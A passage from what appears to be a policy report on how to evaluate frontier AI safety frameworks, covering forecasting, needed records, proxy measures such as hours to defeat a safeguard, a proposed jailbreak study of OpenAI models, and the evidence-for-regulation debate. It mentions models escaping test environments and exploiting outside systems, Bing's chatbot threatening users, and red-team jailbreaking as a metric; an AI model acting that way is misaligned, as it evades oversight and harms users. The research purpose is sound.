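For rare disasters, most estimates have to come from experts, whose record so far is poor. Experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. One remedy is to have experts discuss their estimates and then revise them, as Alaga and colleagues suggest for grading frameworks, though they caution that participants may be swayed by the leading experts instead of the strongest arguments.

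Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. This objection is strong for loss of control but much weaker for ransomware, where criminals attack often enough for researchers to compare a prediction with what happened. An international standard on risk assessment already calls for such comparisons, according to Ziosi and colleagues. If a company published its forecast of ordinary cybercrime before each release, outsiders would have some basis for judging how far to trust its method on rarer events.

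### The records researchers would need

All of these designs depend on records that companies mostly keep private or may not keep at all.

| Record | What it should contain | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Date, model version, tools, scores and failed runs | Check whether a result came before the decision it supposedly caused |
| Safeguard performance | Hours needed to defeat it, and harmless requests refused, at release and later | See whether protection lasts |
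| Near misses | Every escape, late alert and narrowly stopped attack, under one definition | Count events common enough to compare |
| Decisions | Date, options considered, reasons, and who objected | Separate the framework's influence from other motives |
| Version histories | Every version of the framework, the model and its safeguards | Establish which rule applied on a given day |
| Usage | Number and type of tasks | Turn counts into rates |

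The last row matters because ten escapes would be alarming in 1,000 test runs but might be a good record in 10 million. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies disclose little about usage, and that researchers often have to piece it together from surveys and voluntary statements. Public databases of AI incidents have incompatible formats and depend on volunteers. Many safeguards are also too new for anyone to know how well they work over time.

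Outsiders need access to the systems as well as the records. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that evaluators who see only a model's answers miss some risks. But deeper access makes it more likely that the developer's designs will be stolen or leaked. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. Secure computing environments might protect both the designs and the questions, but researchers have barely explored the problem.

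Funding also affects access. Ziosi and colleagues list proposals to make evaluators more independent, including shared funds, a regulator that rotates assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could help the federal government assess models' cyber abilities. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income.

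The most valuable records may be the hardest to get. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an employee's written concern about a product can later help an opponent in court. They argue that companies will avoid documenting dangers unless the law requires it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives other developers the same incentive to avoid written records. Companies could deposit sealed records of each major decision with an independent archive, which would release them to researchers after, say, five years. A court might still demand them sooner, so this would work only with legal protection.

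New rules could supply part of the data. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state has not yet made these recommendations law.

### Checking that a proxy means something

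A proxy outcome is a measurable result that stands in for a harm too rare to count. A natural choice is the number of hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, but researchers should check three things before relying on it.

The measure has to be repeatable. If one team needs two hours to defeat a safeguard and an equally skilled team needs 40, the time depends more on the team than on the safeguard.

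A proxy also has to predict something closer to real harm. Researchers could check whether safeguards that take longer to defeat also leave novices with worse plans, or whether fewer people use the model successfully for fraud. Fraud is common enough to count, though what works against fraudsters may not work against someone building a weapon. Plausible proxies can fail this check. Written biology exams suggested that models would help novices far more than they did in the laboratory. Casper and colleagues also cite a review in which many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was.

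Finally, improving the proxy has to reduce the harm. Suppose a company tries three safeguards on the same model. Experts need 5, 10 and 20 hours to defeat them, and successful fraud falls by 40, 42 and 43 per cent respectively. The first five hours bring most of the reduction. If the company went from 10 hours to 20, it could truthfully report that its safeguard had become twice as hard to defeat, but fraud would fall by only one more percentage point, perhaps because the remaining criminals have moved to another model.

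Even a valid proxy can stop working once companies have a reason to improve their scores on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company could train its classifier on its testers' favourite methods, or choose less skilled testers. If regulators punished companies for near misses, staff might record fewer of them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that measurement changes what it measures, so the instruments need the same continuous scrutiny as the technology.

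Researchers can detect gaming by periodically bringing in a new team of testers. If the usual testers now need 40 hours to defeat a safeguard but equally skilled newcomers need seven, the company has mainly learned to stop the usual testers. Researchers can also pair measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as the hours needed to defeat a safeguard and the rate of harmless requests refused.

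### A study that could start now

OpenAI first applied its framework's High safeguards to biology in July 2025 and to cyberattacks in February 2026. For about seven months, the stronger protections covered one danger but not the other, which gives researchers an unusually good opportunity to evaluate the framework. The study suggested below, which is original to this report, would use that gap.

The evaluation would test whether a framework makes safeguards harder to defeat than they would otherwise have been. Researchers would take three OpenAI models, each with the safeguards it had at release: one from before July 2025, one from between July 2025 and February 2026, and one from after February 2026. Experts would try to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and another for cyberattacks. Researchers would randomly assign them to the six combinations of model and danger and stop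 each attempt after 40 hours. Nobody would tell the experts what the framework required for each model.

If the framework made a difference, biological safeguards should improve sharply at the first date and cyber safeguards at the second. If OpenAI was simply getting better at security, both should improve together. The table shows invented results, in hours, for each case.

| Model released | Biology, if the framework matters | Cyber, if the framework matters | Both, if it does not |
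|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the two dates | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| After February 2026 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the first case, biological safeguards improve eightfold at the first date while cyber safeguards improve twofold, so the framework's effect is a factor of four. At the second date, cyber safeguards improve eightfold and biological safeguards twofold, so the effect is again a factor of four. In the second case, both sets of safeguards improve by the same factor at each date, so the effect is a factor of one, meaning no effect.

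The researchers would publish their analysis plan before starting. The main result would be the average of the two factors, calculated on a logarithmic scale because the hours vary widely. They would treat an attempt that reached the limit as taking at least 40 hours. They would also report how many harmless requests each model refused and how useful the jailbroken answers were.

If attempts on the same target typically differ by a factor of about three, the study would need 14 attempts for each combination, or 84 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fourfold effect. If attempts took 10 hours on average, paying the experts $520 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's top reward for jailbreaks, would cost about $440,000.

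A factor close to one would count against frameworks. Its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.6, which would rule out a fourfold effect but not a small one. A large factor would also count against them if dated records showed that OpenAI had already approved the same safeguards, on the same schedule, for reasons unrelated to its framework.

Those records are essential because OpenAI's thresholds take effect when a model becomes more dangerous, and a company without a framework might strengthen its safeguards then for the same reason. Researchers could look for this at developers without a framework whose models later reached similar test scores. They could also compare safeguards within Anthropic, which applied its third-level protections to biology in May 2025 and has no threshold for cyberattacks. If the framework strengthens safeguards, Anthropic's biological safeguards,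 but not its cyber safeguards, should have improved sharply at that date.

The main practical obstacle is that OpenAI would have to run old models with their old safeguards. If it could not, UK AISI's test records might be used instead. Either way, the study would measure only how strong the safeguards were, and it could not show whether attackers stopped by the safeguards found help elsewhere.

### Whether governments should wait for the evidence

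Even quick studies take months, and lawmakers have to make decisions before the results arrive. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, calls this an evidence dilemma. Acting too early can lock in ineffective rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that such a standard would make the evidence harder to gather. They pointed out that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the industry. Tobacco and fossil-fuel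 companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

Casper and colleagues also objected that the article did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. A general note was later added to the article saying that some authors had other affiliations. The objection is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it does not address the article's argument.

More importantly, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning a type of model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures and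 found that in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

They also answer two likely objections. The first is that 15 measures would burden developers, and they reply that documentation is far less burdensome than a ban and that the leading companies have already promised much of it. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

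Bommasani's later work is closer to this position than the 2024 article might suggest. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a 2025 *Science* paper by Bommasani and 19 others on how policymakers can add to the evidence now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, of which he was a lead writer, counts historical analysis, modelling and simulations as evidence, so it does not require governments to wait for an observed disaster. The two sides now differ mainly over how much proof a costly substantive rule, such as a compulsory pause, needs.

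Catastrophes are so rare that a government that insisted on seeing fewer of them before it acted could wait for centuries. Any workable standard therefore has to accept indirect evidence, which supports Casper and colleagues on one point. Their claim that process rules have little downside is less secure. Responsible Care was almost entirely about process, and it did not reduce its members' pollution. Process rules add to public knowledge only if researchers can see what companies report, and California's law mostly prevents that.

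When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But two years later, his administration recommended mandatory testing, emergency shutdown powers and a possible cap on AI systems that design their own successors. By then, models had escaped their test environments and exploited outside systems in dozens of incidents, according to Random Lengths News.
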